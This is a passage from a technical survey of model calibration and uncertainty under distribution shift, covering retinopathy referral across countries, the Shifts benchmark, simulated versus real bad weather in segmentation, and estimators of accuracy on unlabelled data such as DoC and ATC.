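Referral helped the plain network much less on the Indian photographs than on the American ones. When it referred the least certain half of the American photographs, its accuracy on the rest rose from 88.6% to 95.9%. On the Indian photographs, accuracy rose only from 86.2% to 87.6%. When it referred 70% of the Indian photographs, accuracy fell to 85.4%, so the network was slightly less accurate on the cases it was most certain about than on the full set.

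Band and colleagues also measured how often a randomly chosen Indian photograph received a more uncertain prediction than a randomly chosen American one. A network that was reliably less certain about unfamiliar photographs would score well above 50%, but the plain network scored 37.6% and the ensemble 41.7%, so both were typically more certain about the Indian photographs. On corrupted images, by contrast, confidence usually falls, though more slowly than accuracy. A clinic that chose its referral threshold on American photographs would probably have referred a smaller share of the Indian ones, although the networks made more mistakes on them.

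The mix of disease grades also differs between the countries. When the researchers resampled the Indian photographs to match the American mix, referral improved slightly, but the ranking of the methods hardly changed. They attribute the rest of the problem to other differences, such as those in equipment and patients.

The network and the preparation of the images may matter as much as the shift. Filos and colleagues used the same two sources of photographs, yet their networks had a lower AUC in India, and dropout beat variational inference there. In the later study, changing one setting in the step that subtracts the local average colour from the images raised the plain ensemble's AUC after 70% referral from 67.4% to 82.2%.

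Tuning had an even larger effect. Band and colleagues repeated the country test, still training only on American photographs but choosing settings on a mixture of American and Indian validation images. Averaged over all referral rates, the radial ensemble's accuracy on the Indian photographs rose from 80.8%, the lowest of all the methods, to 94.6%, the highest. The plain ensemble's stayed at about 91%. A few hundred labelled photographs from the place of use (733 in this case) may therefore help more than choosing carefully among published methods.

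These results partly support the advice to use ensembles. Every method's ensemble had a lower ECE than its single network on both shifts, except for dropout on the country shift, where the two were equal. But a plain ensemble was not the best choice on either shift. Under the severity shift, a single dropout network had an ECE of 0.06, compared with 0.15 for the plain ensemble. Ensembles also did not clearly improve referral under the severity shift. Five of the six were slightly less accurate than their single networks after referring half the cases, though most of these differences are within the variation between runs. However, these ensembles had three members, while those in the 2019 benchmark had ten.

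### The Shifts tasks

*Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) introduced the first version of the Shifts benchmark, which contains no images. Most of its data come from services of the Russian company Yandex, and the organisers used the same data splits for a public competition, the Shifts Challenge. *Shifts 2.0* (Malinin, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2022) added two tasks, one of which uses brain scans.

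| Task | What the model predicts | In-distribution data | Shifted test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Temperature and type of precipitation, from 123 measurements and forecasts | Tropical, dry and mild climates, September to early April | Snowy and polar climates, May to July |
| Translation | Russian text from English | News and parliamentary text | Posts from the website Reddit |
| Vehicle motion | Where nearby vehicles will go in the next five seconds | Moscow in dry weather | Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, including rain and snow |
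| Brain scans | Which points in a 3D scan belong to multiple sclerosis lesions | Four hospitals in France and the Netherlands | A hospital in Lausanne |
| Ship power | The power a cargo ship's engine is using | Certain wind speeds and dates | Other wind speeds and dates |

Each task also has a shifted development set that differs from the shifted test set. For example, the shifted development set for vehicle motion comes from two Russian towns and one Israeli city.

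The main score is R-AUC, with an error measure suited to each task. Temperature prediction uses squared error, so the curve falls fastest if the model defers the predictions with the largest errors first. In most tasks, Malinin and colleagues compute the score on in-distribution and shifted data together, because a user does not know in advance which kind will come next. A model can get a better (lower) R-AUC either by making smaller errors or by identifying them better, and the score does not separate the two. It also does not measure calibration.

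The organisers' baselines were mostly ensembles, which need no information about the shift and work for almost any task. The table compares them with single models. The brain scan figures cover only the shifted hospital, while the other figures combine shifted and unshifted test data.

| Task and model | Networks or models in the ensemble | R-AUC, single | R-AUC, ensemble | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
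| Temperature, decision trees | 10 | 2.320 | 1.335 | −42% |
| Precipitation, decision trees | 10 | 0.180 | 0.164 | −9% |
| Translation, transformer | 3 | 34.80 | 34.57 | −1% |
| Vehicle motion, behavioural cloning | 5 | 12.91 | 10.57 | −18% |
| Vehicle motion, deep imitative model | 5 | 14.32 | 15.16 | +6% |
| Brain scans, convolutional network | 5 | 9.87 | 7.40 | −25% |
| Brain scans, part-transformer network | 5 | 6.47 | 2.88 | −55% |
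| Ship power, neural network | 10 | 10.97 | 9.52 | −13% |

Ensembles improved the score in seven of the eight comparisons, so the advice to use them, which came from tests on corrupted images, holds reasonably well outside image classification. The benefit varied widely and was smallest on text, as it was in WILDS.

The ensemble's large gain on temperature came mostly from better uncertainty estimates. A single model had a mean squared error of about 4.7, so handing over its predictions in random order would give an R-AUC of half that, about 2.3. Its actual R-AUC was 2.32, which means its uncertainty estimates were almost useless for finding its large errors. For the ensemble, random order would have given 2.0, and the actual R-AUC was 1.34.

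Lakara, Seth and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty and Robustness to Distributional Shift Using Real World Data*, objected that retention curves do not reflect the size of the predicted uncertainty. They grouped the temperature predictions by predicted spread, as ECE groups predictions by confidence, and compared this spread with the typical error in each group. The gap averaged 3.6 times the predicted spread for a single model and 1.1 times for the ensemble. The ensemble was far better calibrated, but in some groups its errors must still have been more than twice the predicted spread.

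In the vehicle task, the behavioural cloning ensemble had a larger average error than the deep imitative ensemble (65.2 against 56.7) but a much better R-AUC, because its uncertainty was a more reliable guide to which scenes were difficult. These figures use an error based on the probability the model assigned to the true path. With an error based on distance from the true path, the deep imitative ensemble did beat its single model.

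In one case on the brain scans, referral improved while accuracy fell. Averaging five runs of a dropout network lowered its overlap with the experts' markings on the Lausanne scans from 54.4% to 50.1%, but improved its R-AUC from 9.71 to 7.89. Part of the improvement on the brain scans may come from a change in how the researchers measured uncertainty, since they used the spread of the predicted probabilities for single models and the disagreement between members for ensembles.

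### One task with both real and simulated data

Ship power is the only task in the benchmark with both real and synthetic data. The real data come from sensors on one ship that recorded measurements every minute over four years. For the synthetic version, Malinin and colleagues kept the recorded speeds, wind and waves but replaced the measured engine power with the output of a physics model. They also used this model to label 2.5 million combinations of conditions sampled evenly across the possible range, including ones that ships avoid, such as high speed in a storm.

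The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error, in kilowatts) of ten-member ensembles. The symbolic model belongs to DeepSea, the shipping software company that supplied the data.

| Ensemble | Simulated, in-distribution | Simulated, shifted | Simulated, all conditions | Real, in-distribution | Real, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 1,076 | 1,099 | 1,427 | 1,264 | 1,928 |
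| Dropout | 1,069 | 1,111 | 1,498 | 1,248 | 1,925 |
| Variational | 1,069 | 1,104 | 1,446 | 1,243 | 1,895 |
| Symbolic | 1,117 | 1,133 | 1,204 | 1,393 | 2,341 |

Every model did worse on shifted data with both simulated and real power, but the same change in wind and dates raised the error by 1% to 4% with simulated power and by 52% to 68% with real power. The physics model calculates power only from the recorded conditions, while a real ship's engine power also depends on unrecorded factors that change over the years, such as marine growth on the hull.

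The ranking of models on simulated data only partly matches their ranking on real data. The symbolic model was the worst on both real sets and on the two simulated sets with recorded conditions, but it was clearly the best on the simulated set that covers all conditions. A user who wanted a model for unusual conditions could reasonably choose it based on that result, even though it had the largest errors on the real shifted data.

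Referral narrows the symbolic model's advantage. On the set covering all conditions, the symbolic model's error was 16% lower than the neural network ensemble's, but the neural network ensemble had the better R-AUC (4.20 against 4.41) because its uncertainty better identified its own large errors. On the real data, the symbolic ensemble had a worse R-AUC (13.56) than the other three (9.13 to 9.52).

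## Simulated and real bad weather in driving images

The ship-power task in Shifts compares real and simulated data for one vessel. Researchers can make a similar comparison with street photographs, because they have pictures taken in real bad weather as well as formulas that add fog or snow to clear ones. Most of this work is on semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class, such as road, car or person, to every pixel. The network also gives a confidence for each pixel, so researchers compute ECE over pixels instead of whole images.

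The usual measure of accuracy is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, it divides the number of pixels that both the network and the label assign to the class by the number that either one assigns to it, then averages the results over the classes. If the label marks 100 pixels as car, the network marks 120 and they agree on 80, the score for cars is 80 / 140, or 57%. Bicycles affect mIoU as much as road does because it weights all classes equally, whereas ECE weights all pixels equally and so depends mostly on road, buildings and sky.

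### Photographs of real bad weather

Many segmentation networks are trained on Cityscapes, a set of 5,000 street scenes from 50 cities in Germany and neighbouring countries, photographed by day in ordinary weather. *ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) provides 4,006 photographs taken on Swiss roads and labelled with the same 19 classes, about 1,000 each in fog, at night, in rain and in snow. It includes only the parts of the recordings in which the bad conditions were intense.

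Bad-weather images are difficult to label because people cannot always see what is in them. The researchers therefore drove each route again in clear daytime weather and matched the two recordings by GPS. Annotators first labelled only what they could recognise in the bad-weather image, then used the clear image and the original video to fill in the rest. Labelling one image took 3.3 hours on average.

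Networks trained on Cityscapes did much worse on these photographs. HRNet, which has an mIoU of 80.4% on Cityscapes, scored 44.8% in rain, 38.4% in fog, 35.1% in snow and 20.6% at night. All five Cityscapes-trained networks in the comparison scored lowest at night.

The two rounds of labelling also record which regions people could not recognise without help. Sakaridis and colleagues used these regions in a score that rewards low confidence there and high confidence elsewhere. Even for networks trained on ACDC, softmax confidence usually scored worse than a constant confidence of 100% (62.5% against 65.3% for RefineNet).

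### Newer networks and calibration

De Jorge, Volpi and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation: Are We on the Right Track?*, asked whether newer segmentation networks are both more accurate and better calibrated under natural shifts. They trained every network on Cityscapes and tested it on other Cityscapes images, on ACDC and on IDD, a set of street scenes from Hyderabad, Bangalore and their outskirts. The older networks were ResNets, and the newer ones were three transformers (SETR, Segmenter and SegFormer) and the convolutional ConvNeXt.

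The table shows four networks from an appendix in which de Jorge and colleagues checked the effect of training settings.

| Network | mIoU, Cityscapes | mIoU, IDD | mIoU, ACDC | ECE, Cityscapes | ECE, IDD | ECE, ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (BiT) | 76.5% | 57.2% | 46.7% | 0.007 | 0.052 | 0.196 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 81.6% | 65.7% | 60.6% | 0.008 | 0.053 | 0.201 |
| Segmenter | 76.2% | 62.0% | 63.2% | 0.008 | 0.041 | 0.186 |
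| SegFormer-B5 | 80.9% | 62.5% | 59.4% | 0.019 | 0.065 | 0.214 |

The newer networks were much more robust but not much better calibrated. On ACDC, Segmenter's mIoU was 16.5 points higher than the ResNet's, but its ECE was only 0.01 lower. ConvNeXt-B's mIoU was 14 points higher than the ResNet's, and its ECE was slightly worse. Across all their networks, de Jorge and colleagues found no clear relation between mIoU and ECE on any of the three datasets. Minderer and colleagues, by contrast, found that more accurate image classifiers also tended to be better calibrated on natural shifts. The metrics' weighting may be part of the reason, since a network that gets better at small, rare objects gains a lot of mIoU while its ECE hardly changes.

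From Cityscapes to ACDC, the shortfall from a perfect mIoU roughly doubled for the newer networks and tripled for the ResNets. The ECE of every network on ACDC was about 40 times the lowest ECE of any network on Cityscapes, which must have been about 0.005. Each network in the appendix had an ECE 11 to 30 times higher on ACDC than on Cityscapes. An ECE near 0.2 makes confidence of little use for decisions with a fixed threshold.

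De Jorge and colleagues also measured how well low confidence identifies wrong pixels, correcting for differences in accuracy. The ResNets did better than the newer networks on Cityscapes but worse on ACDC, so someone who chose a network for this purpose using clear images would have chosen the wrong one for bad weather.

Later networks may be better calibrated. *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024) reports on a competition that tested networks on ACDC and several altered versions of Cityscapes. The winning team started from DINOv2, a transformer pre-trained on a very large image collection, and added a single linear layer. Its networks had ECEs of 0.017 to 0.025, averaged over five test sets. If the test sets counted equally, the best-calibrated network had an ECE of at most 0.085 on ACDC, less than half the figures in the table.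 The team did not know why its networks were so well calibrated. Large-scale pre-training cannot be the whole reason, because a small transformer pre-trained only on ImageNet also had an ECE of 0.017, though its mIoU was only 44.9%.

### Recalibrating for bad weather

De Jorge and colleagues tried three post-hoc calibrators, all fitted on Cityscapes images:

- Ordinary temperature scaling helped on Cityscapes but brought only small relative gains on IDD and ACDC.
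- A clustering method sorts the fitting images into 16 groups by their features and fits a temperature for each. A new image gets the temperature of the nearest group. This also helped little, because no group of clear street scenes resembles a snowstorm.
- Local temperature scaling trains a small network to predict a separate temperature for every pixel from the image and the raw class scores. It was the best of the three on shifted images, especially on ACDC, where for some networks it even beat a single temperature fitted on ACDC images.

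They also fitted the clustering method and local temperature scaling on Cityscapes images with random changes in colour, brightness and contrast. This brought no consistent improvement. Adding real images from IDD and ACDC to the fitting set helped on the shifted data, but it made local temperature scaling worse calibrated on Cityscapes.

Fitting a separate temperature for each group can raise the overall ECE even with suitable images, because calibration errors in different groups may have cancelled before. Suppose a network is underconfident by 0.10 on one half of the images and overconfident by 0.10 on the other half, at the same confidence levels. Its overall ECE is zero. If new temperatures make it overconfident by 0.05 on both halves, each half is better calibrated, but the overall ECE rises to 0.05.

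### A fog formula and real fog

In Hendrycks and Dietterich's code, the fog corruption scales each pixel's brightness x to between 0 and 1 and computes

new value = (x + c × f) × m / (m + c)

Here f is that pixel's value in a random cloudy pattern ranging from 0 to 1, m is the highest value in the image, and c increases with the strength (1.5 at strength 1, 2.5 at strength 3 and 3 at strength 5). The code then clips the result to between 0 and 1.

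The standard optical model of fog, which physics-based simulators use, also needs the distance d from the camera to the object:

new value = x × t + A × (1 − t), with t = exp(−β × d)

A is the brightness of the fog, β is its density, and t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera.

Real fog leaves nearby things fairly clear and hides distant ones, while the corruption formula adds haze regardless of distance. For example, a car with brightness 0.2 in front of a wall with brightness 0.6 differs from it by 0.4. At strength 3, with m = 1 and the same f for both, the formula shrinks this difference to 0.4 / 3.5 = 0.11 wherever the car is. In the optical model with β = 0.02 per metre, or a visibility of about 150 metres, the difference is 0.33 if the car and wall are 10 metres away and 0.05 if they are 100 metres away. In ACDC, a network trained and tested in fog had lower scores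 for people, riders and bicycles than similar networks had in the other three conditions. Sakaridis and colleagues think this is because such objects are small and lose contrast when far away.

The snow formula whitens the picture and adds blurred white flecks, but doesn't put snow on the ground. In real snow, the same network design scored lowest on road and pavement, which look alike under snow. The brightness formula makes images brighter, so it is a poor substitute for night.

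Physics-based simulated fog may not be a good substitute for real fog in training. In the ACDC comparison, a network trained on Cityscapes images with simulated fog scored 45.6% on real fog, while RefineNet trained on the clear images scored 46.4%. A method that also used real foggy photographs reached 51.2%.

### Does simulated weather rank networks correctly?

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested whether networks that are accurate on corrupted images are also accurate in real bad weather. They list 26 combinations of network and decoder trained on Cityscapes. They applied the 15 standard corruptions to the Cityscapes validation images at strength 3, because earlier work had found strength 1 too weak and strength 5 too strong. They correlated the networks' mIoU on these images with their mIoU on ACDC.

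| Corruption formula | Real condition in ACDC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All four conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The standard corruptions don't include rain, so there is no figure for it. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the overall correlation that corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing networks, but that some individual corruptions are not. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a larger benchmark, includes the same kind of comparison and the same conclusion.

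The correlations for single conditions don't consistently rise with the realism of the simulation. The snow formula leaves the ground bare but has the highest correlation, and simulated frost correlates better with real fog than simulated fog does. The correlations are also imprecise. With 26 networks, the 95% interval around 0.349 runs from about −0.05 to 0.65, and it should be wider because many of the networks share a design.

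A synthetic weather test is useful for predicting accuracy in real bad weather only if its results correlate with that accuracy more strongly than results on clear images do. Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation: Can We Use Synthetic Data?*, made this comparison with 40 networks trained on Cityscapes. Accuracy in ACDC's real fog had a correlation of 0.70 with accuracy on images altered by the fog formula, 0.78 with accuracy on the unaltered Cityscapes images, and 0.82 with accuracy on images from a physics-based fog simulator.

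Loiseau and colleagues also adapted Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to generate street scenes that fit a Cityscapes label map, and prompted it for fog, rain, snow or night. Images from a larger version of the generator had a correlation of 0.89 with real fog. The advantage over clear images was greatest at night, where images from the standard version had a correlation of 0.85, more than double that of clear images.

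The fog formula's correlation was 0.70 in this study, about twice the 0.349 that Agnihotri and colleagues found. The two studies used different networks, and with so few networks the choice can change the result considerably.

### From accuracy to calibration

Agnihotri and colleagues measured mIoU and two other kinds of accuracy, but not confidence. Signed ECE is average confidence minus accuracy, so it can be very different in simulated and real fog even if the simulation predicts how far accuracy will fall. Suppose a network labels 80% of pixels correctly in both. If its average confidence is 0.85 in simulated fog and 0.93 in real fog, it is overconfident by 5 points in simulated fog and 13 in real fog.

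A correlation also does not measure the size of the error. It would be perfect even if every network scored exactly 20 points lower in real fog than in simulated fog. Ranking by accuracy cannot replace ranking by calibration either, since the networks tested by de Jorge and colleagues differed widely in mIoU on ACDC but had almost equal ECE.

The BRAVO challenge comes closer to a test of calibration. Vu and colleagues combined mIoU, ECE and four measures of how well confidence separates correctly from incorrectly classified pixels into one score for each test set. Across submissions, the score on Cityscapes images with simulated raindrops on the lens correlated less with the score in real rain (0.80) than with the scores in real fog (0.88) and real snow (0.85). The score with simulated lens flare had a higher correlation with the score in real rain (0.94). These correlations therefore seem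 to reflect general differences in quality between submissions more than any similarity between simulated and real rain. It is also impossible to tell from the combined score whether ECE alone would correlate in the same way.

There is more direct evidence that simulated weather can help correct confidence. Loiseau and colleagues fitted a temperature for each predicted class on their generated images and applied these temperatures to the real photographs. ECE fell for 90% of the networks at night, 92.5% in fog, 95% in snow, 100% in rain and 72.5% on Indian streets. These percentages count even slight improvements, and temperatures fitted on real bad-weather images worked better.

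The generated weather did not have to match the real weather. Calibration in real rain improved for every network even when the researchers fitted the temperatures on a mixture of cities, seasons and weather types that left out rain. Roschewitz and colleagues similarly found that texture photographs helped whether or not they resembled the task's images.

None of these studies reports the ECE of the same networks on both formula-generated weather and ACDC. That comparison would show whether the networks rank the same by calibration in the two settings, and it would need no new data, since the corruption code and ACDC's validation labels are public.

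## Predicting accuracy from confidence on unlabelled data

Loiseau and colleagues used simulated weather to correct a network's confidence on real photographs. Researchers have also used altered images to estimate a network's accuracy on unlabelled photographs. A hospital with a new scanner can quickly compute a network's confidence on thousands of new images, but doctors need time to label them. If a given fall in confidence always came with the same fall in accuracy, researchers could learn the relation on corrupted images, whose labels they already have, and apply it to the scanner's images. They would then also know the size of the calibration error, which is the difference between confidence and accuracy.

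### Three estimators

The simplest estimator is average confidence (AC), which takes the network's confidence at face value:

estimated accuracy = AC(new) = (1/n) × Σᵢ cᵢ

Here cᵢ is the confidence on image i, and n is the number of new images. The estimate is off by the size of the signed ECE, which is zero when the network's average confidence equals its accuracy.

Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, proposed the difference of confidences (DoC), which is the fall in average confidence between ordinary test images and new ones:

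DoC = AC(clean) − AC(new)

In the simple version, the user subtracts DoC from the known accuracy on clean images. This removes any overconfidence that was already there before the shift. In the fitted version, the user first learns from labelled shifted images how much accuracy falls for each point of confidence:

estimated accuracy = accuracy(clean) − (a × DoC + b)

Guillory and colleagues fitted this line separately for each network.

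Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which needs no shifted images with labels. It has two steps:

1. On labelled clean images, choose a threshold t so that the share of images with confidence below t equals the network's error rate.
2. On the new images, estimated accuracy = the share of images with confidence of at least t.

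If a network is right on 76% of clean images, the threshold t is set so that 24% of them have confidence below it. If 40% of the new images fall below t, the estimated accuracy is 60%. Garg and colleagues also tried a version that replaces confidence with negative entropy, which is high when the network concentrates its probability on few classes.

### How a fitted slope can mislead

The figures in this table are invented for illustration.

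| Images | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Mild corruption | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Strong corruption | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| New photographs | 0.70 | 0.51 |

On the mild corruption, confidence falls by 0.10 and accuracy by 0.15. On the strong one, they fall by 0.20 and 0.30. The fitted slope a is therefore 1.5, and b is zero. On the new photographs, confidence falls by 0.10, so the estimated accuracy is 0.76 − 1.5 × 0.10 = 0.61, but the true accuracy is 0.51.

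The fitted slope still helps, since average confidence would have given an accuracy estimate of 0.70 and the simple version of DoC 0.66. But the user would believe the network was overconfident by only 0.09 on the new photographs, when it is overconfident by 0.19. The user cannot detect this error without labels, because average confidence is the same on the new photographs as on the mild corruption.

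### From corruptions to natural sets

Guillory and colleagues tested how well a fitted line transfers, using 12 ImageNet networks, from AlexNet to ResNets trained on heavily altered images. They fitted the lines on 11 ImageNet-C corruptions (the noise, weather and digital groups) and tested them on three kinds of data:

- Eight other corruptions: defocus, glass, motion, zoom and Gaussian blur, speckle noise, spatter and saturation.
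- Six natural sets: three versions of ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-Vid-Robust, which consists of video frames.
- ImageNet-A, which they kept apart because its collectors chose pictures that a network got wrong.

They compared DoC with other measures of how much the new images differ from the clean ones. One uses entropy instead of confidence. Fréchet distance and maximum mean discrepancy compare the network's features on the two sets of images. The rotation method tests whether a simple model can tell from the features how an image has been rotated. The discriminator methods train a classifier to tell the two sets apart and use its success as the distance. The table gives each estimator's average error in predicting accuracy, in percentage points.

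| Estimator | Other corruptions | Natural sets | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume that accuracy is unchanged | 32.8 | 23.4 | 86.5 |
| Average confidence | 7.5 | 8.7 | 47.6 |
| DoC, simple | 4.3 | 7.2 | 47.4 |
| DoC, fitted | 3.9 | 5.0 | 38.8 |
| Difference of entropy, fitted | 4.5 | 7.5 | 52.4 |
| Fréchet distance, fitted | 3.8 | 11.3 | 71.3 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy, fitted | 4.9 | 10.4 | 73.8 |
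| Rotation, fitted | 9.4 | 11.5 | 66.5 |
| Discriminator (AUC), fitted | 4.2 | 20.7 | 94.0 |
| Discriminator (error rate), fitted | 5.2 | 33.5 | 110.9 |

The paper's text gives the error of average confidence on the natural sets as 9.2 points, not 8.7, but the ranking is the same with either figure.

Fitted DoC had the lowest error on the natural sets and was practically tied for the lowest on the corruptions. The order of the other estimators changed a lot, and the rank correlation across all nine between error on corruptions and error on natural sets was only 0.3. Fréchet distance was the best on corruptions but worse than plain average confidence on natural sets. One discriminator had an error of 5 points on corruptions and 34 on natural sets, where assuming that accuracy had not changed would have given a lower error. Testing only on held-out corruptions would have suggested that almost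 any of these measures works.

The line fitted on corruptions lowered DoC's error on the natural sets from 7.2 to 5.0 points, but the gain depended on the choice of corruptions. When Guillory and colleagues fitted the line on the eight other corruptions instead, the error was 6.6 points, hardly better than with no fitting.

Fitting in the opposite direction worked badly. Lines fitted on the six natural sets gave errors of 7.0 and 9.6 points on the two groups of corruptions, compared with 5.8 and 4.3 for the simple version of DoC. The relation between confidence and accuracy on the natural sets was therefore too different to help on corruptions. However, six sets are few for fitting a line, especially as three of them are versions of ImageNet-V2.

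For nearly every combination of network and natural set, the estimators based on confidence overestimated the network's accuracy, as in the invented example. Overestimates are the dangerous errors for a user who wants to know when to stop trusting a network.

### Blur, altered training images and ImageNet-A

Fitted DoC did worse than average confidence on two of the eight held-out corruptions, defocus blur and Gaussian blur. Guillory and colleagues do not explain why. The fitting group contained no blur, but that cannot fully explain the result, because DoC beat average confidence on motion, glass and zoom blur. So the relation between confidence and accuracy varies even among corruptions that look alike.

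DoC also helped much less with networks trained on images altered by methods such as AugMix, and it gave no benefit for the network trained with both AugMix and DeepAugment. Guillory and colleagues suggest that fitting on synthetic corruptions may do harm here, because these networks are designed to withstand them. Such a network may respond quite differently to noise than to a sketch.

Among the natural sets, average confidence was within 5 points of the true accuracy on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and the easiest version of ImageNet-V2, but its errors were much larger on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. DoC roughly halved the error on each set. Its error on the renditions and sketches was still larger than the error of average confidence on the sets of ordinary photographs.

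Every estimator failed on ImageNet-A. Fitting DoC on the natural sets instead of corruptions reduced its error from 39 points to 29, which is still too large to be useful.

Guillory and colleagues also compared DoC with an ensemble of five ResNets of different depths. A single ResNet-101 with DoC estimated its own accuracy better than the ensemble did, on both corruptions and natural sets. Applying DoC to the ensemble improved its estimates too.

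### Thresholds instead of slopes

ATC avoids the problem of choosing shifted images to fit on, but it assumes that the share of images that are misclassified but above the threshold t stays equal to the share that are correctly classified but below it. The choice of t makes these shares equal on clean images. On new images, the accuracy estimate is off by the difference between them, and it is too high when the first share is larger.

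Garg and colleagues compared the estimators on many datasets, using the simple version of DoC. The table gives average errors in percentage points for DenseNet-121 networks after temperature scaling on clean images. On Living17, they used the same corruptions and natural sets twice, once with the kinds of animal the network had trained on and once with other kinds from the same groups.

| Test images | AC | DoC, simple | ATC, confidence | ATC, entropy |
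|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, new photographs | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 11.9 | 11.1 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| ImageNet, natural sets | 6.0 | 5.8 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet-C | 8.5 | 7.9 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| RxRx1 (cell images) | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Living17, familiar animals | 10.5 | 10.1 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Living17, other animals | 26.1 | 25.7 | 14.5 | 11.4 |

DoC barely improves on average confidence here, which seems to contradict Guillory and colleagues. The improvement is small because the simple version of DoC corrects only for the difference between average confidence and accuracy on clean images, and temperature scaling has already removed most of that difference.

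ATC did better than both other methods on corruptions and on natural sets, but which of its two versions did better depended on the type of shift. On ImageNet, the entropy version was clearly better on the natural sets and the confidence version was clearly better on ImageNet-C. A ResNet-50 gave the same result.

New kinds of animal made accuracy predictions far worse than the standard shifts did. On Living17, they raised the error of average confidence from 10 points to 26 and roughly tripled that of ATC. Garg and colleagues also fitted a line for DoC on the familiar subclasses of four such datasets and tested it on the new ones. Fitting cut DoC's error by 39% to 61%, from 22–30 points to 9–18, which is still large. ATC without fitting was more accurate on three of the four.

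They also proved that no estimator can work for every kind of shift. The same unlabelled images can be compatible with different accuracies. In an invented example, a shadow appears on 90% of scans of sick patients and 30% of scans of healthy ones, half of all patients are sick, and the classifier answers "sick" whenever it sees a shadow. It is right on 75% of the scans with a shadow and 87.5% of those without, or 80% overall. At a new clinic, 72% of scans have a shadow. There are two possible reasons:

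- The clinic sees more scans with shadows, but a shadow means the same as before. Accuracy is 0.72 × 0.75 + 0.28 × 0.875 = 78.5%.
- The clinic has more sick patients, 70% instead of 50%, and sick and healthy patients look the same as before. Accuracy is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 84%.

A network that was calibrated at the old clinic has an average confidence of 78.5% in both cases, but it is perfectly calibrated overall in the first and underconfident by 5.5 points in the second. No analysis of the unlabelled scans can distinguish the two cases. A relation learned on corruption suites does not cover the second case, because those suites keep the class frequencies fixed.

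### Ranking networks on 29 test sets

An estimator may be good enough for choosing between networks even if its estimates are wrong. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *ODP-Bench* with ten estimators, 1,444 trained networks and 29 shifted test sets, two of them text. For each test set, they computed the rank correlation between the networks' estimated scores and their true accuracies.

The table averages their figures over the four corruption suites (CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C, ImageNet-C and TinyImageNet-C) and over 22 natural image sets, leaving out the two text sets and one half-synthetic set. The last two columns cover only ImageNet, where the same 109 networks were evaluated on every test.

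| Estimator | What the score uses | Corruption suites | Natural sets | ImageNet-C | Natural ImageNet sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COTT | Predicted against known class frequencies, with a threshold | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Agreement | How often networks give the same answer | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| ATC | Share of predictions above a threshold | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| COT | As COTT, without the threshold | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
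| Neighbourhood invariance | Whether slightly altered copies get the same class | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Nuclear norm | Size and spread of all predicted probabilities | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| DoC | Change in average confidence | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| MaNo | Another norm of the predictions | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Dispersion | Distance between classes in the features | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
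| Meta-distribution energy | Average energy of the predictions | −0.60 | −0.36 | −0.51 | −0.38 |

Every estimator ranked networks less reliably on the natural sets than on the corruption suites. Yu and colleagues point out that earlier papers most often tested such estimators on corruption suites.

The same three estimators lead on both kinds of data, and the rank correlation between the two orders is about 0.7. Further down, dispersion rose from ninth place to fourth and COT fell from fourth to seventh. On ImageNet alone, ATC went from joint first on ImageNet-C to fourth on the natural sets. DoC lost the most, perhaps partly because of how the benchmark used it. Yu and colleagues describe its score as the difference between two average confidences. Guillory and colleagues combined that difference with each network's accuracy on clean images. If the benchmark did not, the score reflects only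 how much accuracy a network loses, and a network that loses more can still be the more accurate one.

Part of the gap between corruptions and natural sets comes from the choice of networks. Some natural sets were tested with only 30 networks, which cover two architectures and differ mainly in pre-training and random seed, so their ranking by accuracy is harder to predict. On ImageNet, where the same networks are used for both kinds of shift, COTT and neighbourhood invariance did about as well on the natural sets as on ImageNet-C. However, *ODP-Bench* reports ImageNet-C results only at strength 5, and Yu and colleagues found that neighbourhood invariance ranks networks less well as corruptions get stronger.

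Accuracy was also easier to predict on some natural shifts than on corruptions. Nine of the ten scores, all but ATC, correlated more strongly with accuracy on ObjectNet than on ImageNet-C. Almost all estimators did well on NICO++, where the background changes. Yu and colleagues suggest that NICO++ changes how images look but hardly changes the relationship between appearance and label.

Estimators performed worst when a network had learned a misleading association. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, most blond people in the training images are women, and the test images show blond men. Networks often label these men as not blond with high confidence, so an estimator that relies on confidence misses the sharp drop in accuracy.

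### The size of the calibration error

As with simulated and real fog, estimates can correlate highly with the true accuracies without being close to them. They can also be close but rank the networks poorly. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, average confidence was within 5 points of the true accuracy for the networks Guillory and colleagues tested. But when Yu and colleagues tested a larger group of networks, DoC tended to rank the less accurate ones higher, with a correlation of −0.69.

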